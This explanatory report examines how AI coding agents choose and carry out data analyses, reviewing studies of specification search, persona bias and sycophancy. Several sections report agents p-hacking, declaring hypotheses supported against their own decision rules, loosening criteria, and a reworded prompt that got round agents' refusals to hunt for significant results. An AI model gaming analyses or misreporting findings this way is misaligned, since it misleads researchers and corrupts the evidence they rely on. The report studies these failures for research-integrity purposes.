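# Separating the choice of method from its implementation in AI-assisted research

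## What does it mean to separate choosing an analysis from carrying it out?

In AI-assisted research, separating method choice from implementation means that a researcher decides what analysis to run and puts the decision in writing before an AI system implements it by writing the code and running it on the data. Method choice covers everything that defines the analysis: the outcome, the sample, the variables, the model, the statistical test and the rule for drawing a conclusion. The separation is meant as a safeguard, because a system that controls both steps can reach a conclusion through choices that no person made or noticed.

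This report concerns assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A coding agent is an assistant that writes and runs code over many steps by itself. Coding agents appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in 2025. The economists Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe a typical session in *Inference After Coding Agents*. A researcher who wants to know how the minimum wage affects employment puts some datasets in a folder, starts the agent and types a request. The request may name an exact research design and come with files that explain the data, or it may be "find me something interesting". The agent then inspects the data, writes code, tries preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report.

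*Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes asking a model for an analysis, rather than for code, as "closer to letting them tell us what to believe". The post also warns against assuming that human control is the safe default. Leaving the high-level decisions entirely to people is a design choice too, and it can make problems harder to find.

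### The stages of an analysis

With the minimum-wage study as the example, the work runs roughly like this:

| Stage | What somebody has to choose | What remains to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to ask about jobs, hours or pay | Nothing yet |
| Estimand (the exact quantity to estimate) | Whose employment, over what period, compared with whom | Nothing yet |
| Data preparation | Which records to drop, how to treat missing values, how to code the outcome | Merging the files and applying those rules to every row |
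| Model | Control variables, form of the equation, method of estimation | Translating the equation into code |
| Estimation | Nothing, if the earlier choices are complete | Running the code to get an estimate and its uncertainty |
| Decision rule | Which results would count as "supported" | Comparing the estimate with the rule |
| Written conclusion | How strongly to word the finding, which caveats to include | Stating the verdict that the rule gives |

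Medicines regulation has the most exact vocabulary for the early stages. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) puts them in a sequence: the trial's objective, the estimand (the quantity to be estimated), the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the number that comes out). Researchers can easily skip the estimand because the question often seems to specify it already. Suppose some patients in a drug trial switch to another medicine halfway through. The trial could be about the effect of being prescribed the drug, switching included, or the effect the drug would have had if nobody had switched, and careful coding can't settle which.

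Fixing the estimand takes only one choice away from the AI assistant and leaves many others. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) asked AI agents whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. They fixed the estimand as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, though an odds ratio would also have been defensible and would have given a different number. Each agent then chose how to clean the data, transform variables and handle missing values, and which control variables, form of equation and estimator to use. It also had to declare whether the hypothesis was supported.

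Implementing a written method still involves choices. For example, if the method is to drop incomplete records and a worker's record has all the wages but no age, whoever writes the code decides whether that record is incomplete.

### Flexibility, and the plans that restrict it

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make during a study about collecting, excluding, combining and comparing data. Their example is the treatment of outliers in reaction times. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found researchers discarding responses as "too slow" beyond 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean, or beyond fixed limits ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. The trouble is that none of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

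A specification is one complete set of such choices, and it yields one estimate. Two defensible specifications can lead to opposite conclusions. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes two people who each asked ChatGPT to chart film budgets and earnings by year. The charts looked almost identical in design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the films in each year for one user and added them up for the other. It didn't tell either user which method it had used. For example, if ten films earn $100 million each in one year and twenty films earn $80 million each in the next, total earnings rise from $1 billion to $1.6 billion while average earnings fall by a fifth. Whether the film business is growing depends on whether the user means total or average earnings.

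P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the actual one if there were no effect; by convention, researchers treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as "statistically significant". Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, insist that honest researchers p-hack, usually without realising it, because people are good at finding reasons for whichever decision produced the result they hoped for. (They include themselves.)

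The usual remedy is an analysis plan, a written statement of the method made before anyone knows the results. Clinical trials have long had them. FDA guidance from 1998 advises trial statisticians to finalise the plan before breaking the blind, which is when they learn who received which treatment, and to keep formal records of both dates. Preregistration does something similar in other fields. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan in a discoverable repository before observing the outcomes, and report all the analyses they planned. Without the last requirement, a researcher could register five analyses and publish only one. Preregistration can also help when the data already exist, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out. This is the usual situation for an agent given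 a folder of files.

A frozen plan is an analysis plan that neither the researcher nor the assistant can alter after seeing results. For example, *Free Energy Heuristics (2026)*, a preregistered study in cognitive science, specified the model to be fitted, the single quantity that would decide the hypothesis and the rule by which the hypothesis could fail. It also listed further checks that could probe the result but could not reverse a failure. The FDA's 2021 guidance sets a demanding standard for detail, requiring an analysis that could be "replicated precisely by a third party". An assistant that receives a plan and a dataset is in much the same position as that third party.

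*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as an assistant's tendency to give answers that fit what the user believes or wants, often at the expense of truthfulness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue about a belief or preference, the response moves towards that cue, and independent judgement or proper correction suffers as a result. Politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify. An answer can be sycophantic without being false, which matters in data analysis because a cue such as "we expect the rise to have cost jobs" might move an assistant from one defensible specification to another.

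### How an assistant can affect a conclusion

An assistant influences the choice of analysis most visibly when a researcher asks which test to use and adopts its recommendation. In that case, the researcher at least knows that a choice was made.

An assistant also makes choices in its code that it never mentions in the accompanying text. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), which presents a system for mapping the choices in large collections of AI-written analyses, calls these silent decisions. The choice to average film earnings was one. A reader of the write-up has no reason to suspect it and would have to read the script to find it.

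An agent can also search, fitting many specifications and using each result to guide the next attempt, and then select which result to report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) distinguishes searching from selecting. The distinction is useful because an agent might search widely but report by a fixed rule, or try only three models and report the most flattering result.

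Choosing an analysis based on the data can make a p-value misleading even when every individual analysis is sound. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that estimates the effect of a minimum-wage rise on teenagers and on adults, then reports on teenagers because the estimated effect there is larger. The code is correct and the description accurate. But the guarantee behind a p-value, that Pr(*p* ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05 if there is no effect, applies to a test chosen without regard to the data. Since the agent picked the test after looking, the relevant quantity is Pr(*p* ≤ 0.05 | the agent picked this test), which can exceed 5%. Revising the analysis after looking at the data is enough to break the guarantee, even if the agent wasn't searching for a significant result.

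Wording is the remaining route. Miao and colleagues quote two agents that had been instructed to hold opposite views on immigration but had obtained nearly the same, mostly negative estimates of its effect on support for the welfare state. One treated the estimates as consistent evidence of a negative effect. The other attributed them to differences between countries and moved on to a model that would adjust for those differences, so its interpretation also influenced which analysis it chose next.

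In principle, a complete frozen plan prevents the assistant from searching through specifications or selecting among results, since there is only one specification to run and one result to report. It also prevents the assistant from influencing the choice of method through suggestions, provided the researcher did not get the method from a chatbot before freezing the plan. The plan limits how the assistant words the findings only as far as the decision rule covers wording. If the rule only requires the phrase "not supported", the assistant can still describe the result hopefully in the surrounding text.

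The agent can still make silent choices wherever the plan has a gap, and it can still make errors, such as writing code that does something other than what the plan states. The plan itself may also be bad. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that a strict reading of preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan and lead to invalid inference. The researcher can also undermine the separation by reading the result, rewording the instructions and running the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues treat this as a separate layer of human selection on top of the agent's own, which is why a frozen plan has to bind both the researcher and the agent. They also note that full specification in advance would avoid the agent's selection problem but give up the flexibility that makes agents useful as analysts, and that most people do not use agents that way.

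### Three ways to divide the work

People who recommend "keeping a human in charge of the method" may mean any of three arrangements, which protect against different things.

In the strictest arrangement, a human chooses the method and an AI implements it. Balaji and colleagues built the software behind ForkSCOPE this way. They specified what each stage of their pipeline should check, what it must refuse to do and which judgements should go to a person, then used the coding agent Claude Code to build it. For a data analysis, this arrangement requires the researcher to know enough statistics to write a plan without gaps. The AI can still make choices it doesn't report or introduce coding errors, and the researcher's own mistakes can go uncorrected.

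In a looser arrangement, the AI proposes and a human approves. The workflow stops at a human gate, where a person must agree to the next step before it continues. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees and when. They make a real decision if they approve a method before any results exist and the proposal includes its alternatives. Approving a finished analysis is closer to proofreading, because the searching and selecting are already over and the person may not see the discarded specifications. In either case, the assistant can still influence the choice through its suggestions, since it wrote the options the person is considering.

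An AI can also write the plan, which is then locked before anyone computes results. This can restrain searching and selecting as firmly as a human-written plan does, and the user needs no statistical expertise. But the assistant chooses the entire method, and locking the plan does little good if the assistant explored the outcome data before writing it, as agents with access to a whole folder are apt to do. The Gelman blog post suggests that it might help to use several agents with different roles and access to different parts of the problem, including the data. One agent could then write the plan from a description of the variables, while another analyzed the data and had to follow that plan.

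### Where an error starts

Some errors come from the assistant alone, such as when it misreads a variable, drops half the sample without mentioning it, or picks the population with the larger effect. Taking choices away from the assistant reduces the opportunities for these errors.

Some errors start with the user. Suppose the minimum-wage researcher asks for a model that controls for how many restaurants were open a year after the rise. If the higher wage closed some restaurants, this adjustment removes part of the job losses the study set out to measure. An assistant that codes the model as requested repeats the error in working code with tidy output. It may also strengthen the error, for instance by confidently justifying the control variable or adding robustness checks that all include it. Research on sycophancy describes both patterns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026)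 lists mimicking user errors among the forms of sycophancy that researchers have studied, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes models that go along with a user's inaccurate suggestion and compound the mistake as the conversation continues.

The way to tell the two apart is to give the assistant the same data and question, without the user's belief or instruction, and see whether the error remains. Some cases are mixed. Suppose a researcher mentions expecting job losses, and the assistant restricts the sample to teenagers without being told to and without saying so. The user supplied the cue, but the assistant made the choice, and a frozen plan that named the population would have blocked it. The same plan would not fix the restaurant control. It would make that error part of the specification, and an assistant told to implement the plan exactly may have less occasion to object.

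## How much do conclusions vary when an AI assistant chooses the analysis?

Human researchers often reach different conclusions from the same data, so experiments with AI need a human baseline. The most useful one comes from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), because two of the AI experiments below reuse its question and survey data. In this many-analyst study, 73 teams of social scientists independently used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits.

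The 73 teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from large negative effects to large positive ones. Slightly more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 verdicts in total: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that it could not be tested with these data. Every team had to submit an analysis plan before running its models, which can stop a team from choosing a method to suit its results but does not prevent different teams from planning different analyses.

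Breznau and colleagues catalogued the choices that at least three teams had made and found that these explained only 2.6% of the variation in estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%.

Some of the spread comes from the task itself. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data held at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. A team that related yearly migration to support for pensions was estimating something different from a team that related the foreign-born share to support for job creation. Fixing the estimand in advance should remove that part of the disagreement.

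### Repeating the same request

Bertran and colleagues did fix it, and their AI agents still disagreed. Besides the red-card question, the agents analysed data from a 2025 randomised trial to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and US election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their declared ideology. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. In each run, the agent started from scratch and had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a statistical model, estimate the effect and say whether the hypothesis was supported.

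On the television question, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed an audit. The agents differed in how many control variables they included, which regression method they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled the election years. Independent runs often led to opposite conclusions.

Two runs are more likely to disagree the closer the verdicts are to an even split. If a share *s* of runs support the hypothesis, two runs picked at random will disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 18% when *s* is 10% and peaks at 50% when *s* is one half. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two coding agents with a neutral prompt, 20 times each. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 runs and OpenAI's Codex in 3, so a second run would have contradicted the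 first about one time in five with Claude Code and one time in four with Codex.

An AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. It passed 67% and rejected the rest for faults such as invented results, the wrong estimand or missing measures of uncertainty. With a neutral prompt, it rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet's runs and 29% of Qwen3 Coder's. The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled its own. On the red-card and programming questions, different models given the same prompt could also differ considerably in how often they supported the hypothesis.

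Bertran and colleagues used five versions of the prompt, which they call personas. One was neutral, a sceptical one described the hypothesis as probably false, and an enthusiastic one described it as probably true. The other two included an instruction to look for supporting evidence, and in the stronger of these the instruction was to find it by any means. Between the sceptical prompt and the strongest one, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Most of that increase came from the instruction to search. The sceptical and enthusiastic prompts, which expressed only an expectation, produced modestly different results.

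Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the original red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own estimate. This test covered only one specification and one dataset, but it suggests that estimates vary less when the written method specifies much more than the estimand.

### Choices that move the answer

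Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how much of the disagreement between agents comes from method choice. They gave ten years of trading records for one large US stock fund to 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) and asked them to estimate the yearly trend in six features of the market. For each feature, Gao and Xiao looked for the single choice that best accounted for the differences between agents.

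| Trend to estimate | Range covered by the middle half of estimates (percentage points a year) | Most influential choice | Share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Counting dollars or shares | 95% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Realised spread (what a dealer keeps after prices move) | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
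| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Ignoring or keeping the sign of a correlation | 17% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that counted dollars typically found it growing by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found it falling by 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right, because share prices changed over the decade. Within each group the estimates were nearly identical, with the middle half spanning no more than 0.25 percentage points, so almost all the disagreement came from the choice of method rather than its implementation. An instruction to measure volume in dollars would have removed it. No single instruction would have done the same for market efficiency or the realised spread, where estimates still differed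 widely among agents that made the same leading choice.

Different models also tend to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used measures based on autocorrelation (how far one price movement predicts the next), while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over short and long periods. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 Codex agents, 34 counted volume in shares, and the spread on that question fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. If a researcher reruns an assistant as a check, ten matching answers may only mean that the model has a strong default. A model that defaults to shares would give the same answer even if the researcher wanted volume in dollars.

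The agents also missed methods that people use. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao think their instruction sheet may have encouraged the trend line because it asked for an average change per year.

Written AI peer review did not settle the agents' differences either. Afterward, 42% changed their measure, but in no consistent direction, and the spread barely changed. Reading the five top-rated reports then narrowed the spread within some types of measure, largely because the agents copied what they had read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

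### Agents with opposing beliefs

The agents in these experiments disagreed even though no one had given them a reason to prefer one answer. Miao and colleagues tested agents whose assigned personas did give them a reason to prefer one. They chose four questions on which published research conflicts: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas. One immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other was a scientist who wanted them relaxed. Agents with either persona received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously.

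Each agent, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, recorded the results and used them to decide what to try next. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 specifications as its finding. With 20 agents per persona on four questions, the experiment produced 160 reported findings.

Opposing personas reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, or two percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Miao and colleagues calculated a gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams from the Breznau study, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The gap in *Z*, the estimate divided by its standard error, was far larger for agents (5.7) than for people (0.6). Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant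 when its *Z* is beyond about 2.

The 72% figure is uncertain because the human gap is hard to estimate. Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between the teams' beliefs and their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and found one. They argued that the earlier analysis had hidden the link by adjusting for the teams' design choices, through which beliefs affected the estimates. Five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two sides. But only 9 of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration, and beliefs were not randomly assigned. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reported that a coding error had dropped 80 data points from four teams, and that the link was no longer significant once they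 restored them. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism.

The comparison between the human teams and the agents has two problems. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they believed the hypothesis, whereas the agents' personas stated views on immigration law. The units may also differ, because Breznau and colleagues standardised the human estimates and the agents reported changes in probability. Neither problem affects the gap between the agents themselves, which is the stronger finding.

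Miao and colleagues also ran the agents on shuffled data, randomly reassigning the immigration figures among the countries and survey years to break any real connection with welfare attitudes. The two personas still reported opposing effects, with a gap of 0.008. Since there was no true relationship to find, the gap can only have come from how the agents analysed the data and what they chose to report.

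Most of the reports looked sound to reviewers. A different AI system, Codex with GPT-5.4, judged that 137 of the 160 (86%) had no major methodological error, and the pass rate was about the same for opposing personas. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then rated 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). However, another agent had already repaired the faulty statistical tests it found, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. Both the AI and the human reviewers worked from a summary of the outcome, sample, controls and model, so they could judge the chosen method but could not catch mistakes in the code. The summary also did not mention the other 99 specifications.

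### Exploration and selection

The logs show when the gap opened. In the first round, opposing personas got nearly the same average results on every question. The averages then drifted apart as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. Miao and colleagues call this exploration and measure it as the growth in the gap between round 1 and round 10. When the agents chose their final specifications, the gap widened again, because they tended to report results that fitted their persona better than their round-10 average did. This extra widening is selection. Written out, with *G* for the gap:

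final *G* = round-1 *G* + (round-10 *G* − round-1 *G*) + (final *G* − round-10 *G*)

The first bracket is exploration and the second is selection. Both contributed substantially on all four questions. A rule for which result to report, such as the median of everything the agent tried, would address selection but not exploration, because the median depends on what the agent chose to try.

The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration works. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (their share of the population) mostly gave negative effects, while those that used the flow (net migration in a period) more often gave positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across the other choices too, the more a choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it. Both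 measures are respectable, so a reviewer who saw only one finished analysis would have no reason to object.

The agents' notes show some of their reasoning. The two agents described earlier, which interpreted nearly identical negative estimates in opposite ways, had both run simple regressions that pooled all the countries. The pro-immigration agent then added country and wave fixed effects, which absorb stable differences between countries and between survey years, so that the estimate rests on changes within each country over time. This adjustment was reasonable, because countries with many immigrants differ from countries with few in many other ways. But the same concern applied to the other agent's estimate, and that agent didn't raise it.

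It would be wrong to conclude that fixed effects were a trick for getting a pro-immigration answer. Across the 4,392 specifications that passed review in a larger pool, which included runs with a neutral prompt, country fixed effects made a positive result somewhat less likely. What the notes illustrate is an agent that kept looking after an unwelcome estimate, while another was content with the same number. (Miao and colleagues also use this pool to calculate an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run.)

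### Fixing the target was not enough

If agents drift towards convenient measures, researchers can try naming the measures in advance. Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question by requiring every agent to estimate the effect of the stock of immigrants on a single composite score of welfare support, so agents could not choose the outcome or the exposure. Anti- and pro-immigration agents still reported different effects, and Miao and colleagues describe the gap as similar to the others. They plot the gap but don't give its size, and they tested this restriction only on immigration, so it is unclear how much the restriction helped.

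The result is still a warning about partial plans, though Miao and colleagues did not test a complete frozen plan. Fixing the target removed two of the seven kinds of choice the agents normally had. They could still decide which countries and survey years to include, how to construct variables, which controls to add and what sort of model to fit, and they still ran 100 specifications and picked one. A researcher who settles the question and the outcome but leaves "the details" to an assistant gives it roughly the same freedom.

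Other experiments make it less certain that a stated belief is enough to shift results. Expectations alone had only modest effects in Bertran and colleagues' study, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that an anti-immigration belief in the prompt did not shift estimates on the same immigration question. The most likely explanation is a difference in procedure. Miao and colleagues made each agent fit 100 specifications and choose one, so even a small leaning had many chances to affect the result, and they reminded the agent of its perspective at the start of every round. Alizadeh and colleagues did neither. But the two teams also used different models, and neither varied these features one at a time.

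### What personas can show about real users

Assigning personas to AI agents allows a cleaner comparison than any study of human researchers who hold their own beliefs. Only the prompt changes, while the data, the AI model and the number of attempts stay the same, so a difference larger than the ordinary variation between runs must come from the prompt. The agents also leave a record of every specification they tried, which people rarely do.

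The personas were strong, though. Besides stating a belief, the pro-immigration prompt told the agent that it approached empirical analysis from that perspective and trusted its own judgement about which findings were most credible. That is fairly close to permission to let the belief guide the analysis. The agent was also playing a scientist who held the belief firmly, whereas a real user is more likely to mention in passing what they expect to find. Sycophancy towards that user might produce the same drift, but the experiment didn't measure it. The enthusiastic prompt in Bertran and colleagues' study, which mentioned a manuscript the user was preparing for a leading journal, was closer to ordinary use and had a small effect.

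The reported gaps are also between personas at opposite extremes. If a neutral agent's result would fall between theirs, either persona alone shifts the result by less than 0.020. None of these experiments included a person who read the intermediate results, argued with the agent or asked for another attempt. Miao and colleagues list that kind of collaboration as future work.

A user who wants a particular answer may not need a biased agent, because they can rerun a neutral one and keep the report they like best. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If a neutral agent supports a hypothesis in one run out of ten, as Claude Code did on the immigration question, ten runs have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one report that supports it.

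## What happens when the user asks for a particular result?

A user who wants a particular answer can also ask for it. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, using data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They ran 640 sessions with two coding agents, combining two framings of the research with four nudges of increasing strength. If spread evenly, that is ten sessions for each combination of agent, paper, framing and nudge. Because the published estimates were close to zero, any inflation should have been easy to see.

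Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. A more elaborate prompt got round the refusal by describing a search through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty. The agents then searched systematically, and the estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open. This makes sense, because in an observational study somebody has to choose the comparison group and the control variables, and each choice can move the estimate. In a randomised experiment, comparing the average outcomes of the two groups already estimates the effect, so there is little to adjust.

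The agents' trouble with that prompt is understandable. Running many specifications is a respectable way to report uncertainty if the researcher reports the whole spread of results, which is called multiverse analysis. The code for an honest multiverse analysis can be identical to the code for p-hacking until the last step, when someone decides what to report.

Requests that sound proper can also lead to false positives. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data where every true effect was zero. A test chosen in advance would come out significant about 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The best of *k* independent tests is significant with probability 1 − 0.95^*k*, so these rates are equivalent to reporting the best of about 15 tests and the best of about 41. Agents sometimes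 corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

### Estimates and verdicts

In these experiments the pressure affected the numbers. Pressure can also change what the assistant concludes without changing the numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore separate two layers of an analysis. The design layer contains the choices about measurement, sample, model and statistical uncertainty. The verdict layer is the step from the resulting estimates to a claim about the hypothesis, ideally made by applying a decision rule and faithfully reporting the result.

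Human researchers' conclusions don't always closely match their test results. Among the 73 human teams that studied immigration and support for social policy, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each run produced a written plan, an analysis script, a table of estimates and a written conclusion without human involvement. Besides the neutral prompt, they tried one that stated a belief and one that asked for support, with 20 runs per agent for each.

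The belief prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The prompt had no visible effect on the estimates. Both agents averaged −0.008 standard deviations with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief prompt. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views.

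The agents' methods looked different under the belief prompt. Claude Code used more countries and simpler models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and more often added fixed effects. But none of these changes was statistically detectable on its own. Alizadeh and colleagues compared conditions on 193 coded items, with only 20 runs per condition, so some large differences would appear by chance. The changes in one agent were also unrelated to those in the other (a correlation of −0.03). The evidence that the belief prompt changed the methods is therefore weaker than the evidence that it left the average estimate unchanged.

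The other prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex supported it in only 5, up from 3.

Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%. With so few runs, that rise could be chance or a modest real shift. About three-quarters of the estimates still did not significantly support the hypothesis, yet Claude Code concluded nine times in ten that it was supported.

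### What happened to the decision rule

Many of Claude Code's neutral plans contained a demanding decision rule, such as declaring support for the hypothesis only if at least four of the six policy outcomes had negative effects at *p* < 0.05. Suppose a run finds negative estimates for all six outcomes, but only two are significant. The hypothesis fails under this rule, but without it the agent can report the same numbers, call the effects "consistently negative", and conclude that the hypothesis is supported.

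Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that left the rule out, rather than to plans that loosened it. Their counts for Claude Code allow a closer look:

| Claude Code, 20 runs per prompt | Neutral prompt | Told to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 | 8 |
| Of those, runs that concluded "supported" | 0 | 6 to 8 |
| Plans without a decision rule | 9 | 12 |
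| Of those, runs that concluded "supported" | 2 | 10 to 12 |
| Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |

(The ranges arise because Alizadeh and colleagues report "at least 10" supporting verdicts among the 12 plans without a rule, and 18 in total.)

Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Only three more plans lacked a rule under pressure than under the neutral prompt. Two of the nine plans without a rule under the neutral prompt led to a supporting verdict, and at that rate three more such plans would add less than one. Of the eight runs that did write a rule under pressure, at least six still concluded that the hypothesis was supported, compared with none of the eleven under the neutral prompt.

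The more telling change, in the last row, is that Claude Code almost stopped quoting its rules when it wrote its conclusions. A rule in a planning document did little good when the agent told to find support also decided whether to apply the rule.

Three runs loosened their criteria openly. One introduced a new rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the estimates came from overlapping survey data and so were not independent, and because counting signs ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Another run reported that its conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose a similar count over the non-significant test that its own main specification called for. The third relaxed its significance threshold.

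Leaving out a decision rule doesn't by itself produce a biased verdict. None of Codex's 20 neutral plans had a section setting out a decision rule, and only 3 of 20 did when it was told to find support, yet it mostly declined to declare support. Without a rule, the verdict depends on the assistant's judgement, and in this experiment the instruction swayed the other assistant but mostly didn't sway Codex.

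The number of Codex runs that used an either-or rule rose from one to five. Under this rule, the hypothesis passed if either the stock of immigrants or the flow of new ones had a significant negative effect. The rule keeps the usual significance threshold but gives the hypothesis two chances to meet it, so a decision rule isn't enough if the assistant writes it while under pressure to find support.

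### Pressure on the write-up alone

Balani and Panda gave a language model a finished summary of statistical results and asked it to explain what the results showed. The model did no analysis of its own, so any distortion had to come from interpretation.

They wrote four summaries of an invented experiment, each with a known correct reading. One showed a real effect. Another showed an apparent effect that was confounded by response length and disappeared after adjusting for it. The other two showed no significant effect. One of these had enough data to make the absence of an effect informative, while the other had too little (24 cases instead of 120) to tell whether there was an effect.

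Each summary came with a request for a neutral description, an honest assessment, a brutally critical review or the strongest positive case. None of the requests called for a false statement. Balani and Panda collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and request, 480 in all. A language model then judged whether each response contained a factual error and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the results justified. Each cell in the table gives the share of responses with a factual error, then the share with a distorted tone.

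| Results shown | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
| Confounded effect | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| No effect, enough data | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| No clear effect, too little data | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

Asking for harsh criticism was at least as risky as asking for good news. Researchers often ask an assistant to be brutal to avoid flattery. Here, that request led the model to dismiss a real and highly significant effect in 29 of 30 responses. The model didn't misquote the statistics, but it found reasons to distrust them, such as the sample size or how similar the effects were across tasks.

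Most of the responses behind the 100% in the bottom right corner correctly refused to claim the positive result that the user wanted, but wrongly called the study a clean null result when it was too small to show that. This is an error, though not sycophancy in the usual sense. A two-way choice between "supported" and "not supported" would hide it, because "not supported" can mean either that there is good evidence of no effect or that there is little evidence either way.

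The tone figures need some care because the labels overlapped. Balani and Panda defined a "tone-only" shift as one where the conclusion stayed correct, but in several cells the judge labeled nearly every response as both a tone-only shift and a factual error. The tone scores are easiest to trust where there were no factual errors. For example, when there was enough data and no effect, the request for a positive case distorted the tone of 90% of responses and the facts of none. Those responses reached the right conclusion but made it sound misleadingly hopeful.

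The experiment is also narrow. All 30 responses in a cell interpreted the same summary, so the percentages measure how consistently the model handled one example of each kind, not how often it would fail on real studies. The two strong requests explicitly asked for one-sided writing, so a model that complied was partly following instructions, as a person would if asked to argue one side of a debate. The answer could still mislead someone who reads it as an assessment.

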